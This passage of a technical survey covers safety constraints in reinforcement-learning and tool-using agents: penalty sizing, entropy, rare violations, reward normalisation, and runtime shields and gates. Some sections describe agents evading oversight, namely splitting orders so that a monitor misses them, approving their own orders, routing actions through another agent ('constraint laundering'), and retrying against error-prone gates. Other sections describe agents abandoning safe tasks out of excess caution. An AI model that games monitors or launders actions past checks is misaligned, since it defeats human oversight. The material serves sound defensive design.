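In the purchasing example, ordering every month earns 100 and the best policy that never overspends earns 50. With B = 100 (in thousands of euros) and η = 5%, the formula gives λ = 50/(0.05 × 100) = 10. In fact, any λ above 0.5 deters the agent completely, because ordering after a repair gains 100 but brings the month's spending to 200.

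A similar bound guarantees an average limit:

λ ≥ (R* − R_B)/φ

φ is B minus the highest expected cost of any policy, counting only the runs that stay within budget. This bound can fail, as it does in the purchasing example. Ordering only when there was no repair uses exactly €100,000 every month, so φ is zero and no finite λ meets the condition, even though the real threshold is 0.5.

Both bounds guarantee that the agent respects the limit, but not that it makes full use of it. If the designer applies a fixed penalty to each run that goes over budget, the optimal policy is also the best one for *some* allowed probability of going over, but the penalty sets that probability only indirectly, so it may not be the one the designer wanted. For a limit on every run, Jiang and colleagues prove equivalence only for an infinite penalty, though a finite one can be enough in particular environments,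 as in the purchasing example.

The published version, Jiang, Mai and colleagues' *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), presents the one-sided guarantee as an advantage over Lagrangian methods. An ordinary Lagrangian rewards runs under budget as well as penalising runs over it, so the former can offset the latter. When only runs over budget are penalised, a larger penalty always pushes the policy towards meeting the constraint.

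In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a high λ and cut it by 5% whenever all recent runs stayed under budget, down to a fixed minimum. On a grid with pits that count against the budget, their agents met an average limit after about 1,000 training runs, while a competing method exceeded it by more than a factor of two. The researchers acknowledge that the starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each environment.

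### Removing actions the agent cannot afford

McMahan and Zhu avoid choosing a penalty. They study *anytime constraints*, which require the running total of costs to stay within the budget throughout every run. When some costs are negative, this is stricter than limiting only the final total. For example, a car that refuels halfway may finish the trip within its fuel budget but still run out before it reaches the petrol station.

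One method adds the running total of costs to the state and removes every action that could take the total over the budget. An ordinary algorithm then solves the resulting problem. The designer has to know the highest cost each action might incur. For example, an order that usually costs €5,000 but could cost €8,000 is allowed only if at least €8,000 of the budget remains.

Checking one action at a time does not keep the agent out of states where it can no longer stay within the budget, so the algorithm has to plan ahead unless the agent always has an action that uses none of the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that a deterministic policy is enough once the state includes how much of the budget has been used, whereas limits on averages may require randomisation.

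Enforcing a budget exactly can take a lot of computing time. If each step offers an item with a value and a weight, choosing the best set within the budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. The number of possible running totals can double with each step, and on a test problem with only 15 steps the exact method took about a minute.

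Rounding makes the problem manageable. Suppose the purchasing agent places at most 20 orders a month and rounds the cost of each one down to a multiple of €500, so it underestimates its spending by at most €10,000. If the designer gives it a budget of €90,000, its true spending never exceeds €100,000. McMahan and Zhu solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds by allowing a 10% overspend.

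Even a slightly smaller budget can sharply reduce the best return. For example, an agent whose only useful purchase costs €100,000 earns nothing with a budget of €99,999. The designer should therefore compare the best returns under the full and reduced budgets before accepting a large rounding step.

### Criticism of penalties on overspending

Moghimi and Ávila Pires argue that the penalties used by Sootla and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues make learning harder than necessary. In *Sauté RL*, the penalty is the same whether the agent overspends by €1 or by €1 million, so an agent already over budget learns little about how to do better. They also cite a proof that dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind most reinforcement learning, cannot in general optimise an all-or-nothing objective of this kind when runs are infinitely long and discounted.

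The penalty of Jiang and colleagues grows with the cost but jumps at the limit. A run that costs €100,000 incurs no penalty, while one that costs €100,001 is penalized for the entire amount at a single step. A neural network that predicts returns has to reproduce this jump, which is difficult. Another version in the same paper avoids this problem by penalizing only the amount above the budget, so the penalty starts from zero at the limit.

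Both methods also merge reward and penalty into one number, so if the designer changes the penalty, the agent has to relearn its predictions of future returns. Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead train an agent to predict rewards and costs separately, including how much the total cost may vary between runs. They add the remaining budget to the state and use a multiplier to limit the expected amount of overspending. Across sixteen simulated navigation tasks, their agent earned higher returns than all the methods they compared it with, including *Sauté RL*, while keeping its average cost within the benchmark's limit.

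Their method does not enforce a limit on every run either. Requiring an expected overspend of zero would leave no margin, so they allow a small tolerance, and 9% of the car's runs still went over budget. A version trained for a single budget reduced this to 0.7%, but its return fell from 33.3 to 30.1. They acknowledge that the method lacks a theoretical analysis.

### Which method fits which limit

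If a budget must hold in every run, the state needs to record how much of it the agent has used, whichever method the designer chooses. For the other limits, the choice of method depends mainly on whether the designer can accept an agent that leaves part of its allowance unused.

| Limit | What a fixed penalty achieves | Methods that can meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never violate | Enforces the limit if it is sufficient | A sufficient penalty, or removing every action that might lead out of the viable states |
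| Violate with probability at most η | Can meet the limit, but often leaves some of the allowance unused | A penalty above the bound of Jiang and colleagues, or a multiplier with a randomised policy |
| Keep an average cost below a bound | Can meet the limit, but often leaves some of the allowance unused | A multiplier with a mixture of two policies, or multipliers in the state |
| Keep total spending within a budget in every run | Works if the state includes the remaining budget and a sufficient penalty exists | The remaining budget in the state, with either a sufficient penalty or the removal of unaffordable actions |
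| Keep the running total within a budget at every moment | As above, if the penalty applies at every step over budget | The running total in the state and the removal of unaffordable actions |

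## Checking that training finds the safe policy

A large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe, but training usually produces a policy that is only nearly optimal. How unsafe that policy can be depends on how far it falls short of the optimum and how far the penalty exceeds the break-even point.

Let M₀ be the most that any policy can gain per expected violation, compared with the best safe policy. Suppose training ends with a policy whose penalised return is κ below the best possible. Each expected violation earns this policy at most M₀ and costs it M, so its expected number of violations is at most

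κ / (M − M₀)

For the €60,000 order, M₀ is 8.7. With M = 20 and κ = 0.5, the bound is 0.5/11.3, or 0.044, so a policy within 1% of the best return can still order without approval up to 4.4% of the time. With M = 100 and the same shortfall, the bound is about 0.5%.

A very large penalty may not give the lowest bound, because raising the penalty can also increase κ. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) derive a worst-case error for their penalty algorithm, and part of it grows in proportion to the penalty weight. If κ grows in proportion to M, raising M eventually stops reducing the bound. Designers rarely know κ, because they don't know the best possible return, so they have to look for the likely causes of failure instead.

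### Entropy bonuses

Many training algorithms reward the agent for acting unpredictably. They add a bonus equal to a temperature α times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of randomness that is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus keeps the agent exploring, but it also makes the optimal policy give every action some probability, including the unsafe ones.

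Suppose a safe action is worth Δ more than an unsafe one. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/α), so it takes the unsafe action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/α))

For the purchasing agent, Δ is M − 8.7. All the penalties in this table are sufficient without an entropy bonus:

| Penalty M | Gap Δ | Unapproved orders at α = 1 | Unapproved orders at α = 5 |
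|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 21% | 44% |
| 20 | 11.3 | 1 in 81,000 | 9.4% |
| 50 | 41.3 | Fewer than 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 3,900 |

To keep the probability below δ, the penalty has to exceed the break-even point by α ln(1/δ − 1). For a probability of one in a million, this margin is 13.8α.

Massiani and colleagues prove the general result for finite problems with deterministic transitions. With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy exactly safe. But for any δ above zero, every large enough penalty keeps the probability of each action that leaves the viable states at or below δ, because raising the penalty lowers the value of those actions without limit while the value of safe actions stays above a fixed level. The most likely action in every viable state is therefore safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. A designer can train with the bonus and then deploy the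 policy's *mode*, which always takes the most likely action.

The required penalty depends on the temperature, as Massiani and colleagues show in a small grid with a cliff along part of the bottom row. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the far side. At higher temperatures, its most likely path runs further from the cliff and takes longer. But if the penalty stays fixed while the temperature rises, even the most likely action eventually becomes unsafe. An agent that falls off the cliff stays there, and since all four actions have the same result, it can choose at random and collect the full entropy bonus forever. With γ = 0.95, that is worth α ln 4/(1 − γ), or about 28α. Ending the run at a failure removes this incentive to fall.

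Massiani and colleagues ended runs at failure in two robot simulations. In one, a pendulum started upright and received more reward the closer it leaned to 40°, where its motor was too weak to hold it. Falling to 90° brought a penalty of 90. They trained 25 policies at each temperature α and tested the mode of each policy in 100 runs, with random disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum force. The pendulum stayed up in 16% of runs after training at α = 0.1 and in all runs after training at α = 0.5, because the policies trained at the higher temperature kept it closer to upright.

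The other robot was a one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 for falling, although a table of settings lists 300. Under similar disturbances, it avoided falling in 31% of runs after training at α = 0.1 and in 83% at α = 1. Without disturbances, it avoided falling in 93% and 89% of runs, respectively. Under the theorem, the optimal policy's mode is safe when the penalty is large enough, but the theorem does not cover continuous motion, and training may also not have found the optimal policy.

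If entropy is causing the violations, they occur when the agent samples its actions and mostly disappear when it always takes the most likely one. This can be checked by running the same test both ways. Language-model agents usually sample their output, so testing only their most likely outputs would provide little evidence of how they behave in use.

### Rare violations

If a risky action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a violation each time, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 tries contain no violation. Until the first violation occurs, every use of the action earns the reward G, and the penalty has no effect on training, whatever its size. The agent needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one violation.

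After that, the estimates are still noisy. At the break-even penalty, M = G(1 − ε)/ε, so the gap between the good and bad outcomes is G + M = G/ε. The standard deviation of an outcome that takes one of two values is the gap times √(ε(1 − ε)), which gives

G√((1 − ε)/ε) ≈ G/√ε

For ε = 0.001, this is about 32 times G, the ordinary reward. The training algorithm has to determine whether the average is above or below zero from results that vary by this much.

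A penalty further above the break-even point makes this easier. The next table shows roughly how many tries it takes before the average result of the risky action is two standard errors below the safe action's reward of 0:

| Penalty | Tries | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times break-even | 484,000 | 484 |
| 2 times break-even | 16,000 | 16 |
| 10 times break-even | 4,900 | 5 |

A penalty slightly above the threshold worked best for Ni and colleagues' landmark-covering agents, but it is a poor choice when violations are this rare. Raising the penalty M helps only up to a point, because the noise grows almost as fast as the signal. The number of tries never falls below about 4/ε, or 4,000.

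Policy gradients, which many algorithms use to update the policy, have the same limit. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if the reward is nonzero only when an event of probability ε occurs, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample's gradient is at most √ε in any direction. The paper is about language models that seldom produce a correct answer, but the proof also applies to a penalty for a rare violation. The bound does not depend on the size of the reward or penalty.

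Violations become rarer still as a policy improves. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that samples with extreme costs grew scarcer as training progressed. Their algorithm replays these samples more often than ordinary ones and reuses samples from earlier policies. Performance got worse when they turned off the extra replay. Replay makes better use of the violations in the data, but it can't add kinds of violation that have never occurred.

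When violations are rare, return typically stays steady for long periods and then drops suddenly, and repeated training runs end with different policies. A designer can check for this problem by counting the violations in the data for each risky action. If there are only two or three, the agent has learned little about the risk. If the designer can identify the risky action, penalising it directly gives a signal every time the agent takes it.

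Rare violations also make the finished policy hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is below 1 in 10 million, a designer needs about 30 million test runs without one. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed for language models. They change the model's parameters so that the event becomes more common, sample from the changed model, and weight each sample by how much less or more likely the original model was to produce it. They tested more than 300 events on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the settings that were easiest to verify. It estimates risks that come from randomness in the agent's own output, so a designer still needs other tests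 for faults in the environment.

### Penalties too large for the network

Most algorithms train a second neural network, the *value network* or critic, to predict returns. Training usually minimises the squared prediction error, which gives a rare, large penalty far more weight than ordinary rewards. Suppose 999 tries earn 1 each, one try incurs a penalty of 999, and the network predicts 0 for all of them. The penalty then accounts for 99.9% of the total squared error, so the next update mostly corrects that one prediction and may make many others worse.

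van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, reproduced the problem with a network that learned to output numbers up to 1,023. Once every 1,000 samples, the correct answer was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a very small step size, which limited the damage from the large number but left the network learning almost nothing in between.

Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, found similar failures in simulated robots that had to reach a position and stay there. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the robot's speed, then repeated the training with the squared speed capped at 4. These are results from one training run per setting, with a penalty weight of 1:

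| Robot | Penalty | Longest stable hold | Value network's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link pendulum | Uncapped | 0.018 s | 26,500,000 |
| Two-link pendulum | Capped | 5.72 s | 1,040 |
| Robot arm | Uncapped | 0.008 s | 1,090 |
| Robot arm | Capped | 9.46 s | 149 |

Averages over five runs showed the same pattern. The cap did no harm here because the robots could learn the task without any speed penalty. Capping a safety penalty is more dangerous, because the cap can reduce a penalty that was large enough to one that is too small.

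### Clipping and normalisation

Training software often limits rewards automatically. DQN, an influential program that learned to play Atari video games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. With that setting, a penalty of 2,000 counts as 1. If the risky action earns 1, the agent then accepts any risk below 50%, instead of below 0.05%. In general, clipping at c raises the accepted risk to G/(G + c) for every penalty larger than c.

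van Hasselt and colleagues point out that clipping changes the objective. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the clipped agent valued eating a ghost no more than eating a pellet, although a ghost is worth at least four times as many points. But simply removing the clipping can stop an agent from learning. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), which trained one agent on 57 Atari games, the median score of a standard agent fell from about 60% of human performance with clipping to nearly 0% without it.

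Van Hasselt and colleagues' *PopArt* method keeps the true rewards and rescales the returns that the network learns to predict. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. This limits how far a single extreme return can disrupt the network. The 57-game agent with PopArt scored 110% with clipping and 101% without clipping. These tests used game scores, where large rewards are fairly common, so they don't show that PopArt can teach an agent to avoid a violation that happens once in a million steps.

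A designer can also divide all rewards and penalties by the same number, which does not change the optimal policy. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026) replaces a reward in the hundreds per step, clipped at ±500, with one of about 1 per step. According to the paper, the larger reward made the critic's updates outweigh the policy's early in training. But if there is an entropy bonus, dividing the rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by 100, so the designer has to reduce the temperature too.

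Normalisation can remove the effect of a penalty's size in language-model training too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, if one answer violates the limit and the other seven earn equal rewards, the violating answer's normalised reward is −√7 (about −2.65), whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000.

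This can make a penalty of any size too small to deter violations. Suppose that in each group, four answers earn a reward of 1 but each have a 1-in-2,000 chance of a violation, while four safe answers earn 0. In a group without a violation, each risky answer scores 1 and each safe answer scores −1. About one group in 500 has a violation, and the violating answer's score can't fall below −2.65. Training therefore reinforces the risky choice, however large the penalty.

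Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that normalising the sum of rewards and penalties changes their relative weights. They trained a driving agent, built on a model that processes images and text, with a target of staying on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. With the usual normalisation, the penalty weight for leaving that area rose nearly to its maximum, but the agent still missed the target. It complied 88.7% of the time on real test scenes. Normalising the reward and each cost separately before adding them raised compliance to 92.8%, still well below 99%.

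Language models that solved school mathematics problems showed a similar effect. The reward favoured short answers, while constraints required correct answers in the right format. With the usual normalisation, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 73.1% of problems correctly, using about 120 tokens per answer. With separate normalisation, it answered 88.7% correctly, using about 257 tokens per answer.

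The easiest way to catch all these problems is to force a violation in the training environment and record the value the policy update receives after any clipping, scaling and normalisation. The designer can then compare this value with the ordinary rewards in the same update. If doubling M doesn't change this value, the penalty has reached a ceiling.

### Missed violations

If a monitor catches only a share q of violations, the effective penalty falls from M to qM. A penalty of 20 therefore makes the purchasing agent ask for approval only if the monitor catches more than 43.5% of unapproved orders (8.7/20). False alarms reduce the effective penalty further, to (q − f)M if the monitor also penalises a share f of safe actions. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, ordering at once is worth 60 − 10 = 50 and asking is worth 51.3 − 2 = 49.3, so the agent orders at once.

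The detection rate can also fall during training, because the agent learns which violations go unpunished. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of direct orders and 10% of orders that the agent splits into smaller ones. With M = 20, a direct order is worth 42, asking is worth 51.3 and splitting is worth 58. Early in training, when most violations are direct orders, the monitor catches about 90% of them. The trained agent splits every order, so the detection rate falls to 10%. The penalty would have to exceed 87 to deter splitting.

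If the agent breaks the rule on every request both before and after training, detections still fall from 90% to 10% of requests, which looks like success on a chart of detected violations. One warning sign is a return that stays above 51.3, the most that the best known safe policy can earn here.

A designer can measure q by planting violations of each known type and counting how many the monitor catches. Each type needs its own detection rate rather than an average over all types, because the agent will favour the type with the lowest rate. An independent audit is still necessary, because the agent may have found a type that nobody planted.

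### Excess caution

A penalty that is too large can make an agent give up on its task, even when it could do the task safely. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for crossing a bridge in 20 steps and a penalty of M for falling off. If it always walks straight ahead, it never falls. But during training it takes a random action 5% of the time, and one random action in four sends it over the edge. Its chance of falling is therefore 1.25% on each step and about 22% over the whole bridge.

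The expected return from trying to cross is then 0.78 × 10 − 0.22M, ignoring discounting. For any M above about 35, the robot does better during training by staying put. If the designer reduces the random actions to 0.5%, crossing becomes the better choice for penalties up to about 395. But by then the robot may have stopped trying to cross, which leaves it no way to discover that crossing has become safer.

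This problem affects algorithms that evaluate actions based on the agent's current behaviour, including its random actions. Algorithms that estimate what the best policy would earn avoid it, but they can still make the agent too cautious if one fall leads the value network to assign low values to every state near the bridge.

Hazra and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the incentive to avoid the water is too strong, the robot never reaches the rock. Their algorithm gives the agent a small bonus for staying within the limit, but the bonus levels off so that extra caution earns almost nothing. Massiani and colleagues saw the problem in training, when some of their hoppers learned at high temperatures to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

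Penalty methods can also make a policy too cautious. Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks with an average cost limit of 25. One penalty method, Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization, finished four of the tasks with average costs between 10.9 and 13.9, about half the limit. Another, which uses a logarithmic penalty, exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks.

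Girgis and colleagues trained one version of their driving agent with a reward that dropped to zero for any scene with a serious safety violation. The share of real test scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3% before this training to 89.7% after it. They explain that once a scene's reward is zero, the agent gets no credit for improving on any other measure.

An agent that does nothing can have a perfect safety record, so the designer should measure task completion separately from violations. If completion is low, the designer can write a simple policy by hand to test whether the task can be done within the limit. If that policy completes the task safely, the limit is not the cause. The designer can then start some training runs partway through the task, such as in the middle of the bridge, or begin with a smaller penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

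### Violations during training

An agent learns from a penalty only through violations that it experiences, finds in recorded data or encounters in a simulation. In the example with a risk of 1 in 1,000, with the penalty set at twice the break-even value, it took about 16 violations to show that the risky action was worse. A penalty large enough to make the final policy safe therefore gives no protection while the agent is still learning.

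Reported violation rates often leave out the start of training. Belouadah and colleagues measure how long an agent takes to return below its cost limit and how often it exceeds that limit, but they measure the frequency only after the first 30% of training. These measures help identify a policy that keeps crossing the limit. On a real machine, the designer also has to count the earlier violations.

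Whether an agent stays within a cost limit during training depends heavily on its starting policy. Gao and colleagues report that their agents stayed within an average cost limit of 25 throughout training on tasks where the initial policy already met it. On navigation tasks, the initial policy exceeded the limit, so the agents violated it before they learned to comply. An average cost below 25 can still include individual violations, so even the first result does not show that an agent can learn a hard constraint without ever breaking it.

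Training in a simulator avoids real damage, but the agent learns only about the accidents the simulator can produce. For example, if a simulated payment system never loses an approval record, the agent cannot learn from any penalty what to do when a real system loses one. A designer can list the ways the limit could fail, check that each occurs often enough in the training data, and compare its frequency with real records. Any kind of failure missing from the training data needs a new scenario in the simulator.

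An agent that must learn in the real world can avoid acting in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can decline to act and has no one to ask for help. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions and experiments only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, so it doesn't have to experience a disaster first to be protected. But the bound on how much reward it loses while learning grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so the guarantee is most useful for problems with few of them, unlike a robot with a camera, which has thousands.

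## Enforcing the constraint at runtime

A check outside the policy can enforce a hard constraint by blocking forbidden actions, whatever the policy has learned. The designer no longer has to work out how large a penalty is enough, but needs software that can tell forbidden actions from permitted ones before they take effect.

### Masking, projection, shields and gates

*Masking* suits an agent that picks from a list of actions. Before each choice, the software deletes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1:

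π′(a|s) = π(a|s)/Z for a permitted action a, and 0 for a forbidden one

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and Z is the total probability of the permitted actions. Suppose the purchasing agent would order at once with probability 0.7, ask for approval with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.1. Masking removes the option to order, so Z is 0.3, and the agent asks for approval with probability 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and waits with probability of about 0.33. If no action is permitted, Z is zero and the formula is undefined. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a default policy in that case.

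*Projection* suits an agent that chooses from a continuous range. It replaces a forbidden action a with the closest permitted one:

Φ(s, a) = the permitted action a′ with the smallest ‖a′ − a‖²

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the permitted set is convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted actions is also permitted. Only one permitted action is then closest to the action the policy proposes. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but cannot drive straight on, does not have a convex set of permitted actions.

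Many limits concern the result of an action, so projection needs a model that predicts the result from the action. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) keep rooms within a temperature band by predicting the next temperature from the airflow and heating. In a simplified version, a room is at 20 °C and has to stay between 20 °C and 21 °C. The model predicts that running the heater at p% of its power will change the temperature by −0.5 + 0.02p degrees in the next five minutes. The permitted settings are therefore 25% to 75%, and projection reduces a proposed 90% to 75%. Projection works less well for purchases, because cutting a €60,000 order to €50,000 would obey the approval rule but might buy an incomplete machine.

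A *shield* looks further ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. It can stand before the agent and pass on a list of safe actions, or stand after the agent and overwrite an unsafe choice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, build both kinds from the same number:

risk(s, a) = the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible

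The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If δ = 0, the problem is finite and the model is accurate, the actions permitted in a viable state are exactly those that cannot lead out of the viable states. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates every risk once, before training, from a model that keeps only the features relevant to safety. The software has to list every state of that model, which limits it to small problems.

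For larger problems, a shield can simulate the future as the agent acts. The shield in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy. If the simulation reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy.

For example, a car might be driving at 17 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. It makes 10 decisions a second and can slow by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 18.06 metres to stop. If the agent proposes to hold its speed, the shield allows it, because the gap at the next decision will be 18.3 metres and the car could still stop. Holding speed again would leave 16.6 metres, which is too little to stop in, so the shield brakes and the car stops 24 centimetres short of the pedestrian.

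*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) looks only one decision ahead when balancing simulated pendulums and drones. If the predicted tilt is too large, a simple backup controller takes over. The switch happens at a smaller angle than the one where the motor reaches its limit, so the backup still has enough force to recover.

A *gate* checks an agent's calls to software tools. *Sapien* (2026), a gate for language-model agents, works in four steps:

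1. The agent proposes a call, such as an order for €60,000.
2. The gate checks the tool, the arguments and the record of earlier calls against its policy.
3. If the policy permits the call, the tool runs and the gate adds the result to its record.
4. If not, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a message that names the argument that failed and the condition it failed to meet.

A record of past calls matters because some violations consist of several calls that are harmless on their own. A check on single orders would miss an agent splitting one large order into two small ones, but a gate that adds up recent orders to the same supplier can stop it.

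### The two-action example with a gate

In Besanson's example, the risky action earns G unless it causes a violation, which has probability ε. Suppose a gate blocks every action that can cause a violation and carries out the safe action instead. With ε = 0.0005, the gate and a penalty of 1,000 compare as follows:

| Reward G | Optimal policy with the penalty | Chance of a violation in 1,000 visits with the penalty | The same chance with the gate |
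|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Safe action | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Risky action | 39% | 0 |
| 1,000 | Risky action | 39% | 0 |

The gate's rule contains neither G nor ε. The designer has to know that the action can cause a violation, but not how likely the violation is or how much reward it can bring. Setting a penalty on the action itself would require knowing the reward.

With the gate in place, the agent forgoes an average reward of 0.9995 per visit when G = 1. The gate also has to act on the choice of action, because acting only after signs of a violation would be too late to prevent it.

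### What the guarantee depends on

A runtime check guarantees a hard constraint if the agent starts in a viable state and five conditions hold:

1. The check can decide whether an action breaks the rule before the action takes effect.
2. Every action goes through the check.
3. The agent cannot alter the check or the information it uses.
4. The check blocks every action that might lead out of the viable states.
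5. At least one permitted action always remains.

Every viable state has at least one action whose possible results are all viable states, and the check allows only such actions. An agent that starts in a viable state is therefore still in one after the first step and, by the same argument, after every later step. Oh and colleagues prove this for both finite and continuous problems.

The first three conditions resemble those for a *reference monitor*, an idea from computer security that Besanson attributes to Anderson and Lampson. A reference monitor is a component that allows or refuses every attempt to use a protected resource, such as a file. It must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with and small enough for people to analyse. Its small size makes it easier to confirm that the check applies the intended rule.

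A reference monitor can usually refuse to open a file without making anything worse, but in a moving car, doing nothing may lead to a collision. The last two conditions deal with this problem.

Agents can get around a check in ways that are easy to overlook. If the purchasing agent can write to the approval records, it can approve its own orders. It could also ask a second agent to place the order, if that agent's orders do not go through the same gate. Besanson calls this "constraint laundering" and proposes that every agent inherit the constraints of the agent that called it, so that an action needs the authority of every agent in the chain. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a policy language that can track such dependencies between agents.

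A fault in the check can also let a violation through. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on an airline's booking tools. They let a call proceed whenever a gate crashed, so that programming errors would not block valid calls. For a hard constraint, a gate that crashes should block the call, provided that blocking is safe.

If the fourth condition holds exactly, so does the fifth, because every viable state has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent in a viable state. But real checks are approximate, and several rules together can forbid every available action. For example, one rule may require the agent to pay an invoice by Friday while another forbids payment without approval from a manager who is on holiday.

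When the constraint can't be met from the current state, designers use different fallbacks, none of which restores the guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer choose the least risky action. When no heating setting could keep a room within its temperature range, Chen and colleagues let their learned policy's action through unchanged, but had a separate planning program minimise the violation first and the cost second.

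### The SARC design for tool-using agents

SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. For each constraint, the designer records its source, its class, the condition to test, where to test it and what to do if the test fails. The class determines which of four enforcement points to use:

| Enforcement point | When it acts | What it is for | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action gate | Before the tool runs | Hard constraints, and escalations that depend only on the state and the proposed action | Block an unapproved order above €50,000 |
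| Action-time monitor | While the tool runs | Limits on amounts that build up during the action | Stop a call when its cost reaches a cap |
| Post-action auditor | After the tool has run, before the next step | Soft constraints, and changes that show only afterwards | Slow down later orders once 24-hour spending reaches €475,000 |
| Escalation router | When another point flags an action for a human | Escalation constraints | Send the first order from a new supplier to a manager |

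Besanson recommends testing a hard constraint before the action whenever possible, because the auditor can only prevent the next violation. In one example, a large order waits up to 10 minutes for a manager to respond. If nobody answers, the router refuses the order. If the manager changes it, the new version goes through the gate again, since the change might break another rule.

*Agentao* (2026), which also runs tool-using agents, either allows each tool call, denies it or asks a person. It applies fixed safety checks before ordinary rules, so a broad permission cannot override a specific prohibition.

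A designer can place a constraint in the agent's prompt, in the code that runs the agent, inside a tool, or in an external system such as a payment gateway. Besanson ranks these from weakest to strongest and never relies on the prompt alone for a hard constraint. A language model can ignore or reinterpret an instruction, or break it through a tool whose effects do not appear in the model's text.

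A model may also break a rule by applying it to false information. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Repeating the policy in the prompt would not help, because the model already has the policy and goes wrong by relying on what the customer said. The gate uses the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

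Putting the rule in the agent's prompt is still useful because the agent then proposes fewer forbidden actions, which saves model calls and managers' time. *Sapien* adds the active policy to the prompt for this reason.

### Missed violations, false blocks and delay

Besanson tested imperfect gates in the purchasing simulation, where agents placed about 26.8 forbidden orders per 1,000 when nothing blocked them. With a gate that missed 5% of violations, 1.32 per 1,000 got through, close to the expected 1.34 (5% of 26.8). When the gate missed 10% and enforcement failed in another 5% of cases, 3.66 did.

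These simulated errors were random. Real errors often have a pattern, which an agent can learn to exploit. Even with random errors, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 63%. The size of the gain then matters again, because a larger gain justifies more attempts.

Gates also block permitted actions. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task and counted a block as false if the solution included that call:

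| Gate | Blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Follow the baggage rules | 42 | 40 | 5% |

All three gates always give the same answer to the same input, but the baggage gate was still incorrect. The last column leaves out missed violations, which a designer has to look for separately, for example by planting known violations.

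When violations are rare, even a small error rate can make most blocks mistaken. Suppose 1 in 1,000 orders breaks a rule and the gate wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 orders, the gate blocks 999 permitted orders and at most 100 violations, so at least nine in ten blocks are mistakes.

Correctly blocking a forbidden call does not ensure that the agent finds another way to do its job. In one airline task, the agent kept proposing forbidden calls and failed all five attempts. A gate therefore needs a limit on retries or a person who can take over.

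The delay depends on who or what makes the decision. Besanson estimates that simple tests on an action's details take microseconds to a few milliseconds, while a call to a strong language model can take tens of seconds. With human review, requests may also have to wait in a queue. Suppose two managers each need 6 minutes per request on average. Under a standard queueing model with random arrivals, a request waits about 1.3 minutes if the managers are busy 42% of the time and about 11 minutes if they are busy 80%. At 80%, the average wait exceeds the 10-minute limit, so the system would refuse many orders that a manager might have approved.

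### Random outcomes and vague rules

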